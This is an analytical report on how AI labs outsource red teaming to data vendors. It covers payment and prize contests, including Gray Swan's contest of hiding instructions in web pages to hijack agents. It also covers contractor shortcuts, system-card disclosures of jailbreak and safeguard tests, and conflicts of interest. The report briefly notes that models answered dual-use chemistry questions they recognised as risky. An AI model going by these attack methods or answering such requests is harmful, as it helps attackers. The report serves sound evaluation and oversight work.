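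Paying only for successful attacks could also distort the attack success rate. If the vendor discards every task that expires, its records will omit failed attempts, and the success rate will be close to 100% whether the model is weak or strong. A client can avoid this by also paying for documented failures, perhaps with a bonus for kinds of violation that nobody else has found.

Prizes reward rare and serious discoveries if organizers write the rules that way. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a competition with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants try to take control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it will come across during a task, such as a web page. This takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot.

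Gray Swan's experience offers some support for prizes. In its first contest, in 2024, models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic withstood many hours of attempts, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. A worker with a two-hour limit might well have given up. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a vendor looking for security experts would probably have rejected. But Kahn doesn't compare the severity of what prize-seekers and hourly workers found, so the main prediction remains untested.

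Prizes also have drawbacks. In the invented example, attempts earn an average of $25 an hour, but 99 out of 100 two-hour attempts earn nothing, and few people can afford to work on those terms. Gray Swan's chief executive said that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, and that the company has had to work hard to keep its community of about 15,000 engaged. Contestants may also keep a good trick to themselves until it can win a prize.

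Santy and colleagues doubt that better payment schemes can solve these problems. They cite a classic experiment with preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. Those who expected a reward drew less once the rewards stopped, and their pictures were slightly worse than the other children's. Santy and colleagues argue that platforms that rely on money and tight control drive people toward shortcuts, and recommend tasks that people find worthwhile in themselves. An experiment with preschool children is weak evidence about adults who need the income. Still, red teaming is easier to make enjoyable than most data work, as the volunteers at DEF CON showed.

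### Workers who use AI to do the work

One shortcut is to have a chatbot do the task. Santy and colleagues cite research from 2023 that found crowdworkers already using language models to finish faster. By 2026 the problem was common enough at OpenAI's contractors that there were specific rules about it. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for it. One contractor said dismissals happened "all the time" in a workforce of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of their work.

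Two of the contractors who spoke to Cox worked for Mercor. The company replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. The contractors were helping to improve OpenAI's models, for example by rating replies, so the dismissals aren't evidence that anyone faked a red-team attack.

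Dismissals also aren't a measure of how common the practice is, because they include only the people who got caught. An internal document told reviewers not to use AI-detection software, which it called unreliable, and to judge a person's work as a whole. Reviewers looked for repetitive words, certain punctuation and suspicious speed. Workers can get around such checks. A retail specialist at Mercor told Dzieza that her job was to write requests that would make a model fail. After managers cut the time for each task from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she switched off the monitoring software and asked chatbots how to change her prompts so that the chatbots couldn't answer them. She then asked another chatbot to make the prompts sound more human.

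Her work is closer to red teaming than the rating at OpenAI is, because she was trying to make a model fail. But she was looking for mistakes in ordinary business tasks, not harmful replies.

An attack written by a chatbot can still expose a real fault. Chatbot use is a bigger problem when the testing finds no faults, because it may have missed some. If many workers ask the same chatbot for ideas, their attacks will resemble one another, and the chatbot may also refuse to suggest the worst attacks. A client that could have run automated attacks cheaply would then be paying human wages for worse ones.

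AI can also influence the scoring. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* cites an interview with Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic, who said that managers told raters to ask Google's Gemini about unfamiliar subjects instead of doing their own research. If reviewers of red-team results did the same, the client would receive an LLM judge's mistakes labeled as human judgments.

A few careless or hostile reviewers can badly distort the measured violation rate when violations are rare. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst, to sabotage the models' training. Suppose 5% of the reviewers in a red-team campaign marked half of their replies, chosen at random, as violations, and everyone else made no mistakes. A model with a true violation rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of about 3.5%. Having two or three people score each reply independently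 would remove most of this error and help the vendor identify the people responsible.

### Spam and unchecked credentials

The most serious published account of failed quality control concerns Scale AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes a 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine of "Bulba Experts", a project in which Scale AI's contractors helped train Google's AI. Internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024 described contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. A former manager said the company once assigned 800 spammers to their team. Some people Scale AI caught came back by using software that hid their location.

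Scale AI replied that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents and the reply could both be accurate, since reviewers could have stopped most of a large volume of spam. Only a check of the delivered data could establish how much Google received. The project supplied training data, and neither the documents nor the former contractors quoted by Inc. described spam in red teaming.

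Spam in a red-team campaign would usually make the model look safer, because gibberish seldom provokes a harmful reply. If 3,000 of 10,000 conversations were gibberish, a reported success rate of 3% would mean a rate of about 4.3% among genuine attempts. A client could detect the spam by reading a random sample of the failed attempts as well as the successes.

In the Inc. investigation, the former manager also said that nobody verified whether contributors had the degrees clients required, although Google's project was supposed to employ experts. Mercor seems to check more. One applicant told Dzieza that an AI interviewer asked specific questions about her résumé and that the company's job offer required a background check. Neither account involved red teamers, and one applicant's experience doesn't show whether Mercor screens everyone this way.

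Vendors that recruit experts don't always give them expert work. A scientist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their vendor had recruited biology specialists but, except on one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. A business specialist on Outlier said that a reviewer with no expertise in the subject had marked down a response, and that managers suggested doing more tasks to raise the average instead of handling appeals properly. Google used to encourage its raters to skip tasks on subjects they didn't understand, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they did understand. Reviewers who did this with red-team results could easily miss harms that take specialist knowledge to recognize.

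Academic credentials may be the wrong test for attackers. In its job advertisement *AI Red Teamer*, July AI asks for writers, storytellers and creative thinkers, which fits Surge AI's observation that its best attackers had a background in creative writing. Gray Swan invites contestants who perform well to do paid work for its clients. A record of successful attacks is more direct evidence of skill than a degree, although the client still needs someone with the right knowledge to judge the model's replies.

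Vendors have put more effort into checking workers' identities. *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Reuters report on complaints that noyb, a European privacy group, filed in October 2026. Noyb alleges that Outlier uses up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and that it repeatedly makes workers submit identity documents and videos of their faces. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators haven't found any wrongdoing.

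This kind of monitoring could catch people who share accounts or paste in text from a chatbot, and it could give an auditor a record of how long each attack took. It can't establish that a worker whose identity has been verified understands a subject such as toxicology. Keeping these records also creates a risk. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) describes at least seven class actions over a breach that exposed contractors' biometric data and images of their screens. A similar breach could expose any secret test prompts shown on a red teamer's screen.

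### Working for an unnamed client

Workers at Mercor often know little about what they are testing or why. Dzieza found that managers referred only to "the client" and gave projects code names. Workers who figured out who the client was couldn't tell even their colleagues. Some invented code names for the code names because they were so afraid of breaking the rules.

Some secrecy improves a test, as when Anthropic didn't tell its crowdworkers which model they were attacking. But a tester who isn't told a chatbot's purpose, such as helping 12-year-olds with their homework, has no particular reason to try the questions a 12-year-old would ask. The vendor can describe the intended users and their likely problems without naming the client.

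Secrecy also affects the evidence about vendors, because workers risk their jobs by talking and journalists may hear mostly from people who are angry or have already left. Nearly all of the some 30 people Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, the requirements grew while the time and pay shrank. That much agreement suggests a common pattern, but the interviews can't show how many of the about 30,000 professionals who Mercor says work through it each week had the same experience.

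### Distress and its effect on the work

Red teamers have to imagine harmful requests and read the replies, and several contractors have sued Scale AI over work of this kind. Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*, reports that a class action filed in January 2025 accused Scale AI and two related companies of not accurately disclosing how disturbing the content would be. According to All Global News' *Scale AI Faces Third Worker Lawsuit in a Month*, the six plaintiffs say that they had to write prompts about violence and abuse, including child abuse, and suffered repercussions when they sought mental health support. Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability* lists the injuries they claim, including depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and "moral injury" (lasting harm from taking part in something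 that violates one's values).

Many red teamers write abusive prompts, although these workers may have been producing data to train safety filters. McKinney's suit also mentioned disturbing prompts, some about suicidal thoughts. No court has yet tested the allegations. In a separate wage case brought by another Outlier worker, Scale AI said it had paid her fairly and complies with the law.

In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 70% of respondents said their employers had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could decline such work or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they didn't sign. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying said opting out might mean having no tasks. In the survey, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support, and only 1% had a limit on the time they spent on sensitive material.

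Distress could plausibly make testers try less hard or quit, but the evidence is thin. One Telus worker said the work could leave them lethargic, sick or unable to continue. The median survey respondent had been with an employer for one year, and only 21% had stayed more than three. Low pay, layoffs and short projects could explain the turnover just as well, and the survey didn't compare people who saw disturbing material with those who didn't.

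Turnover would matter a lot in red teaming, because a few people often find most of the violations. If two of a vendor's five best attackers leave between one model and the next, the second model may look harder to break only because the testers have changed. The most disturbing subjects may also go to the few testers who can tolerate them. One worker, a former victims' advocate, told the survey's organizers that they had always signed up for sensitive tasks. Someone with that background might be an excellent tester, but a few such people will think of fewer attacks than a larger and more varied group.

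Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at the vendor Accenture, suggested limiting work with sensitive content to between six months and a year, then moving people to other jobs at the same pay. This would protect workers, but it would also remove testers just as they became skilled. A vendor that adopted the limit could have departing testers and their replacements attack the same version of a model for a while, so that the client could tell whether a change in results came from the testers or the model.

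## What labs and vendors disclose about outsourced tests

A new model can look safer than the last one because the testers changed, and readers can allow for this only if they know about the change. People outside the developer learn about such changes mainly from the system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a flagship model released that September, describes several tests of the model's safeguards by outside organizations, some in much more detail than others.

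### Three outside tests in one system card

The table compares three of these tests. Four unnamed organizations looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads could take control of the agent. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, checked whether the model refused dangerous requests about biology while answering harmless ones. "Not stated" means that OpenAI's description of the test omits the information, though OpenAI or the testers may still have done the work or recorded the figure.

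| | Four private organizations | Gray Swan | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of tester | Not stated | Stated | Stated |
| People | Experienced with OpenAI's models; number not stated | Attacks came from contests; number of contestants not stated | Not stated |
| Hours | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Instructions | Aim and severity criteria, but not the brief | Kinds of harmful action, but not the contest rules | Not stated |
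| Version tested | Exact version not stated | A version with safeguards on | A version with safeguards on |
| Number of attacks or requests | Not stated | 1,810 | Not stated |
| Scoring | Forbidden help gained, then loss of capability | Success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts | Blocked requests, plus refusals identified by AI judges |
| Result | No jailbreak met the criteria | 8.5% success within 15 attempts | Refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse; allowed 95.3% of harmless ones |
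| Fixes | General process only | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI doesn't name the four organizations, so readers can't tell whether any of them is a data-labeling company. The organizations combined human expertise with automated methods and had worked with OpenAI on several earlier launches. They used a special testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack. Ordinary users don't see this information, so failing to find a jailbreak with the interface is better evidence that the safeguards work than failing to find one through a chat window.

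However, OpenAI counted only jailbreaks that unlocked behavior its policies forbid and left the model able to do the work. Some tricks fail the second condition because they confuse a model so badly that its answers are useless. For cyberattacks, OpenAI measured this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The four organizations found no jailbreak that met both criteria, but they may have found lesser ones. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't use the rule of three to work out an upper limit on the success rate.

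OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and OpenAI says it put mitigations in place. So an outside search can find nothing while others find faults worth fixing. The outsiders didn't necessarily do poor work, since the internal searches had access to the model's reasoning and to confidential safeguard policies, and OpenAI may have counted less severe findings.

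Gray Swan's result is easier to interpret. The attacks came from contests in the first months of 2026, so nobody had designed them for Astra. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, so Astra resists old attacks better. Contestants who could adapt their attacks to Astra would probably succeed more often.

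OpenAI gives more exact figures for computing time than for human testers. It estimates that one part of its automated attacks on Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialized processor), counting only the model under attack. In its card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search but mentions "expert humans and external testers" without a figure. A headcount of the human testers would help only if it separated the groups. Meta's headcount for Llama 2 combined vendors' testers with Meta's own employees.

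Readers also need to know what the testers were attacking. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports internal and external red teaming of its cyber safeguards. It also explains that when Fable 5's filters detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. A red teamer who got a harmful reply would therefore have to find out which model wrote it so that the right one could be fixed.

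### How long a result lasts

OpenAI released Astra's successor less than eleven weeks later, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists among the card's highlights that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse and responded by adjusting how the new models refuse high-risk requests. The four organizations' result for the September model is therefore weak evidence about the November model, although both are called Astra.

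SecureBio also tested the new model and published its own account, the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio says it received access on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. It tested several variants, some with safeguards switched off. One early variant, without the outer filters that check for biological content, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused such requests under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Variants with the public product's full safeguards had refused them throughout.

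The account gives dates, describes the variants and follows one fault from discovery to repair without telling readers how to exploit it. A data vendor could supply the same information, although SecureBio isn't one. Because the retest used the same requests, it shows only that OpenAI fixed the known problem.

### What outside testers may publish

A tester's contract determines whether it can publish such an account. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The assessors sign nondisclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidential information and factual accuracy. Several organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, have published reports after this review.

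One clause treats as confidential any work an assessor "created or discovered" using an unreleased OpenAI model or an unreleased version of a model. If an assessor finds a serious fault in October and OpenAI repairs it before launching the model in November, the faulty version never becomes public, so the finding stays confidential unless OpenAI approves its release. Another excerpt ends the duty of secrecy for everything except trade secrets after two years, when the model will probably be obsolete.

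SecureBio's account of an unreleased variant shows that outside testers can publish such findings. The excerpts come from contracts for pre-release assessments, and a data vendor's terms may be stricter or looser. The assessors' contracts treat their own terms as confidential, so a vendor bound by a similar clause would need the client's permission even to explain its silence.

### Three ways to repeat a test

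Someone else could try to repeat a red-teaming result by rescoring the same transcripts, rerunning the same prompts, or repeating the whole exercise with new people, and they would need different information for each.

| Way of repeating the test | What it needs | What secrecy can remove | What a model update can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring transcripts | Complete prompts and replies, scoring rules, qualified reviewers | The transcripts or the rules | Nothing |
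| Rerunning prompts | Prompts, model version, safeguards, settings, number of tries, scoring method | The prompts or the settings | The version originally tested |
| Repeating the exercise | Brief, recruitment rules, time, pay, tools, model version, scoring rules | The brief or the working conditions | The version originally tested |

Rescoring a model's saved replies shows whether different reviewers would have counted the same number of violations. This can be done years later, because the saved replies stay the same even if the model changes. But readers need the replies to do this, and some public releases omit them for safety reasons.

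Rerunning prompts can expose errors in the original setup. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected its figures for HealthBench, a medical test, because it had configured the test wrongly. An outsider with only the published figures would probably not have noticed the error.

Long conversations are harder to rerun because a tester's fifth message may respond to the model's fourth reply and make no sense if that reply changes. A new tester could keep the general plan and adapt the wording, but would then be partly redoing the red teaming.

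Developers can also change the test. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores across its system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It asks the private red-teaming organizations to submit their complete attacks so that it can reproduce their findings, even when no outsider can.

Repeating the whole exercise is expensive, but it is the best check on a claim that skilled people searched and found little. New testers need the original brief, since different instructions can change the results, and similar hours, pay and access to the model. They don't need the old transcripts, and it is better if they haven't seen them. A developer could therefore keep every dangerous reply secret and still publish most of what outsiders need to repeat the test. Outsiders would also need access to the version originally tested. If the developer has retired it, they can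 show only whether its replacement has similar faults.

### Scale AI's test of cyber misuse

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), published by the vendor Scale AI in November 2026, reports the results of a test the company ran on six models that September. The test used 1,849 human-written prompts, each a single message, covering eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate.

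An LLM judge counted a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack rather than defense and was specific enough to act on. The worst-performing model, whose weights are public, produced violations on 44% of the prompts (roughly 800). All the closed models from leading developers stayed below 16% (no more than 295 violations each), and the two best were below 1% (no more than 18 each).

Those figures allow a partial check on the judge. It can't have wrongly flagged more than 18 replies from either of the two best models, so false alarms weren't a serious problem for them. But most of those models' replies were presumably refusals, which are easy to score. The open-weight model probably gave many more partial answers, which judges score less accurately. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people confirmed only 22% of the violations flagged by an older judge. If the same share held here, the open-weight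 model's rate would fall from 44% to about 10%. That would still be far worse than the two best models, but might be no worse than a closed model with a rate of 15%. The Scale AI judge may be much more accurate than the older one. Having cybersecurity experts check a few hundred replies would help settle whether it is.

The overall rates are also weak evidence about any one kind of attack, since a model could have an overall rate below 1% and still be weak against one particular tactic. Eight capabilities and 20 tactics make 160 combinations, so an even spread would put about 12 prompts in each. If a model passed all 12, the upper confidence limit on its violation rate there would still be about 22%, even if the prompts were independent.

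Oathout and colleagues also explain how Scale AI grades findings in its red-teaming work. Graders first read only the prompt and decide what the user was asking for, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent question look malicious, and a harmless reply can have the opposite effect. They then read the reply and judge how much closer it brought the user to causing harm. For example, working attack code brings a user closer than an explanation does, because the user no longer has to write the code and only needs to find a target.

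The two grades together determine how serious the finding is. A working scanner for software weaknesses is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. The graders score the whole conversation, so a model fails if it supplies a complete tool in three harmless-looking pieces. They also fail a model for refusing a legitimate request. These rules seem sensible, particularly hiding the reply until someone has graded the prompt.

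Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs software, then asking cyber experts whether what it built is dangerous. But the published rates come from the simpler September test, in which each attacker sent one message and an LLM judge scored the reply. The rates are useful for quickly comparing how often models comply, but they don't measure how far a patient attacker could get with an agent.

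Outsiders can check some of this by applying the grading rules to their own conversations and measuring whether two reviewers agree. They could also write new cyber prompts and test whether open-weight models answer more of them than closed ones. This would be a rough check of the main finding, but failing to reproduce the 44% would prove little, because the prompts and perhaps the models would be different.

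An outsider could rerun the original test only with the prompts, the six models' names, versions and settings, and the judge and its instructions. Rescoring the test would require the prompts and the models' replies. The published summary of the results includes none of this and describes the models only as open-weight or closed.

It would also help to know how the prompts were written, because prompts selected for breaking one model will make that model look worse than its rivals. For an earlier test, Scale AI explained that its red teamers worked together on site and wrote 91.5% of the prompts from scratch without targeting any specific model. By contrast, attackers designed the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test for Astra to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says those models' lower scores are to be expected.

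### What secrecy protects

Publishing transcripts of successful cyber or biology tests could give attackers working instructions, and a universal jailbreak could help them get many other harmful answers. OpenAI's testers learned which stage of its safeguards had blocked each attempt, and releasing all of that feedback would show attackers how the defenses work. Companies also have a legitimate commercial interest in keeping their attacks private, since a good set takes time to build and a rival could copy it.

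Publishing a test can also ruin it by letting models learn the answers in training, as Christina Knight, then in charge of safety and evaluations at Scale AI, pointed out in *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025). Keeping a test private doesn't fully prevent this, because testing a closed model normally means sending the prompts to its developer's computers. When Scale AI opened its first leaderboards, which ranked models on general tasks such as coding, it decided to test each model only once unless it saw little risk that the model would be trained on the questions. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* welcomes the protection that private tests give against leaks but notes that they are less transparent than public ones, and suggests that a mix may be necessary. Testing each model only once is also a problem for safety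 tests, because a developer can change a model's safeguards without replacing the model. The vendor must then either expose its questions again or leave the new safeguards untested.

None of these reasons covers everything that developers and vendors leave out. The number of testers, the hours they worked and the number of attempts wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or train a model to pass the tests. A vendor could publish a standard summary of these figures, the dates, the model version, the share of work done by the most active testers, the scoring rules and how closely reviewers agreed. It could describe the brief in general terms when the exact wording was sensitive. Some clients might object that staffing figures reveal what they paid, but a range would usually be enough.

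Shared definitions would make such summaries easier to compare, because two vendors can now mean quite different things when they report a "severe" jailbreak. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it is working with others in the industry on a common system for rating jailbreaks.

Some testing companies already publish results while keeping their questions secret. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists each model's score by name. In the test of safeguards against chemical misuse, a single attack had a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers can compare models and see how scores change with new releases, but they have to trust the scoring. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index combining four public evaluations with one of the company's own. Outsiders can rerun the public evaluations, but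 developers can also train on them.

An auditor could examine the secret material under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI has allowed something similar. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, it trained a version to be dangerous to estimate the worst that others could do with it. Repeating this work would have been very expensive, so outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and test records. OpenAI says it changed its process in response and published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others. An auditor with similar access to a vendor's work could reread a random sample of failed attacks and check whether the system card described them fairly.

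The vendor could also place the full transcripts in escrow with a trusted third party, which would release them only to an approved auditor or after a serious incident. To prove that nobody had edited the transcripts after the deposit, the vendor could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if the contents change. The fingerprint wouldn't prove that the vendor had deposited every transcript, so the auditor should compare the file with the developer's own log of every message the testers sent.

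### When vendors fail to keep secrets

Labs gain little by giving up openness for secrecy if their vendors can't keep the material secret. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had been managing clients' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, including instructions that Google had marked as confidential and material from projects for Meta and xAI. Scale AI said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing of documents from its systems.

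The documents mostly concerned training, and the report didn't show that anyone had misused them. But secret test prompts in such a document would have lost much of their value, even if nobody could prove that a developer had seen them. A client relying on a held-out test should therefore ask who could open the files and whether the vendor logged access.

The later breach at Mercor, which exposed images of workers' screens, suggests another way prompts could leak. A vendor may secure its prompt database but leave copies of the prompts in the software that monitors its workers. Deleting screenshots once reviewers have approved the work would limit the damage from a breach, but auditors would then have less evidence of how testers spent their time.

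### Conflicts of interest

A data vendor can profit whether its red teaming finds few violations or many. If it finds few, the developer gets a reassuring paragraph for its system card and may hire the vendor again. If it finds many, the developer may buy data from the vendor to fix them, and may then pay the same vendor to test the repaired model.

There are good reasons for the same vendor to find a model's failures and repair them. Someone who has spent a week drawing out bad medical advice knows a lot about what the model gets wrong, and can use that knowledge to repair it. The conflict of interest becomes serious when the vendor also reports whether the repair worked. The developer could keep the original vendor for repairs and hire a different company to test them with fresh prompts.

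In answer to the charge that payment buys favorable results, OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the findings. It also argues that assessors need stable funding, which is fair, since few organizations could do skilled testing for free. Paying the same fee whatever the findings removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but not the hope of another contract. OpenAI presents its long relationships with private red-teaming organizations as a strength because the testers learn its policies and refine their attacks, but these relationships also give the testers more to lose if they upset OpenAI.

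A company that helps fund a test can still get an unfavorable result. Google DeepMind helped fund the prizes for Gray Swan's latest contest, yet Google's newest model does worse than OpenAI's on chemical misuse in Gray Swan's tracker. One comparison can't show that funding never affects the results, but readers can see the models' names and scores. Readers can't tell from the published summary of Scale AI's cyber test whether any of the six models came from a client.

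Scale AI also has an unusual conflict of interest because one developer owns much of it. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake, and Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new AI effort while keeping his seat on Scale AI's board. Reuters reported within days that Google, then Scale AI's largest customer, planned to end the relationship. OpenAI had already been reducing its work with Scale AI and said it was phasing that work out. Scale AI said it remained independent and would keep protecting customers' data.

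The clients' main worry was that Meta might learn about their unreleased models, and there is no public evidence that it did. A red-team vendor would hold even more sensitive information than a labeling vendor, since it knows which attacks work. Meta's stake in Scale AI is also a reason to look closely at Scale AI's comparisons of Meta's models with competitors'. Naming the models in the cyber test would let readers see whether one of Meta's was included and how it ranked.

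People who move between governments and vendors create a different kind of conflict of interest. Before joining Scale AI, Knight was a senior policy adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements with both. Michael Kratsios moved the other way in 2025, from managing director at Scale AI to director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that Scale AI also signed a research agreement with the government's AI testing center in February 2025.

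Such moves bring useful knowledge to both sides, and few people have experience testing advanced models. There is no evidence that Knight or Kratsios acted improperly. But an official who hopes to work for a vendor may be reluctant to criticize its methods, and a vendor that hires an official may learn what the government plans to test next. Governments can reduce the risk by requiring officials to disclose job talks and stay out of decisions about a prospective or recent employer.

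## Governments that have worked with data vendors

The United States government has tested how dangerous AI models are, both on its own and with outside help. Its best-documented agreement with a data vendor is between Scale AI and a small office at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The office began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

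### The agreement with Scale AI

The institute chose Scale AI as its first outside evaluator in February 2025. According to the company's announcement, the two would develop tests together, possibly in subjects such as math, reasoning and coding, and developers of any size could then have Scale AI run them. A developer could test a model once and share the results with a network of government institutes around the world, or keep them private.

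The institute already had a more direct way to test models. In August 2024, NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that OpenAI and Anthropic would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Developers without such an agreement could use the Scale AI arrangement, which required less of them because they could decide whether to share a result after seeing it. If they shared only their good results, the government would get an overly favorable picture of the industry.

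FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* described Scale AI as "authorized" to assess models on the institute's behalf. That sounds like accreditation, in which an authority checks a laboratory's competence and impartiality against a published standard and can withdraw its approval. NIST accredits laboratories for other kinds of testing through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, which sends assessors to the laboratories and gives them proficiency tests.

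Scale AI's agreement is a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory and a company do research together. Federal law lets the agency contribute staff, facilities and equipment to such an agreement, but not pay its partner. Neither Scale AI's announcement nor FedScoop's report mentions an inspection of the company's testers, a check of its reviewers' error rates or a limit on Scale AI's business with the developers it would test. A developer could truthfully say that the government's chosen evaluator had tested its model, but would be wrong to imply that NIST had certified the result.

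FedScoop reported that the Defense Department also gave Scale AI a one-year contract in 2024 to develop a way to test the department's language models. The company says it has run similar projects with South Korea, the United Kingdom and other governments.

### What the partnership produced

The first published product, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, appeared on October 28, 2026, about 20 months after the agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry after Scale AI asked which area of national security to start with. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale AI, says experts from CAISSI and elsewhere in government helped set the scope and question categories.

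DualChem has 600 questions about subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemistry experts, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Each question is "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help a legitimate researcher or someone who wants to do harm. Sehwag gave FedScoop the example of a question about synthesizing a protein, since a similar process could produce a useful substance or a dangerous one.

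Scale AI ran about 30 models on the questions. They were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on either figure is about four percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between models may be due to chance. The margin for a single subject would be wider, about nine points if the questions were spread evenly over five areas of chemistry.

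These percentages measure how much chemistry a model gets right, not how well it does on a safety test or how often attacks on it succeed. Higher accuracy makes a model more useful to chemists, but it could also make the model more useful to someone planning a poisoning.

The researchers also tested whether a model's help improved people's answers. Participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. This is more direct evidence of risk than an alarming transcript, because it measures how much the model helps a person. But the participants already knew some chemistry, so the result doesn't show how much a complete beginner would gain. It also doesn't show whether the model would help someone make something in a laboratory.

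Models also often recognized that a question was dual-use and answered it anyway, and their ratings of how serious a question was agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when they saw high risk and little benefit, but they didn't. This is a reason to doubt that a model will be careful just because it recognizes a danger. But some of these answers may have been appropriate, because a dual-use question can have a legitimate use. To count violations, somebody would first have to decide which of the 600 questions a model should refuse.

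### An expert benchmark instead of a crowd

DualChem isn't red teaming in the usual sense, because the question writers deliberately avoided openly hostile prompts and nobody tried to overcome a model's refusals over a long conversation. A good result would therefore not show that a model can withstand an attacker.

The choice of a benchmark suggests that the government wanted specialists and a repeatable test from a labeling company. CAISSI can put the same 600 questions to each new model and compare the scores, whereas a crowd would have to attack every model afresh, and its members would change. A data vendor can also recruit dozens of chemists at short notice more easily than a small federal office can. But one project is weak evidence of the government's preferences, and the choice may have been Scale AI's as much as the government's.

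Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that DualChem's questions are held out. This makes DualChem more trustworthy than a public benchmark, although each test of a closed model exposes the questions to its developer. Scale AI also sells training data to developers, so it has to keep the staff who write that data away from the questions.

### Scale AI's plan for government testing

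Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposed in May that the government extend this arrangement to frontier models generally. Government agencies would choose which risks to examine. Developers would provide early access to their models, and outside evaluators would build and run the tests and deliver the findings. The agencies would then interpret the results and warn other agencies, industry and the operators of critical infrastructure. The company says none of this needs new legislation or a new agency.

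Scale AI's case starts from the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could write working hacking tools. Anthropic alone decided which organizations got early access and time to prepare. Scale AI argues that the US government shouldn't depend on developers to assess and disclose the risks of their own products, and that it has no standing capability to assess those risks independently. Scale AI made a similar argument in 2025, saying that in-house testing would be costly and slow to build and would probably still fall short of demand.

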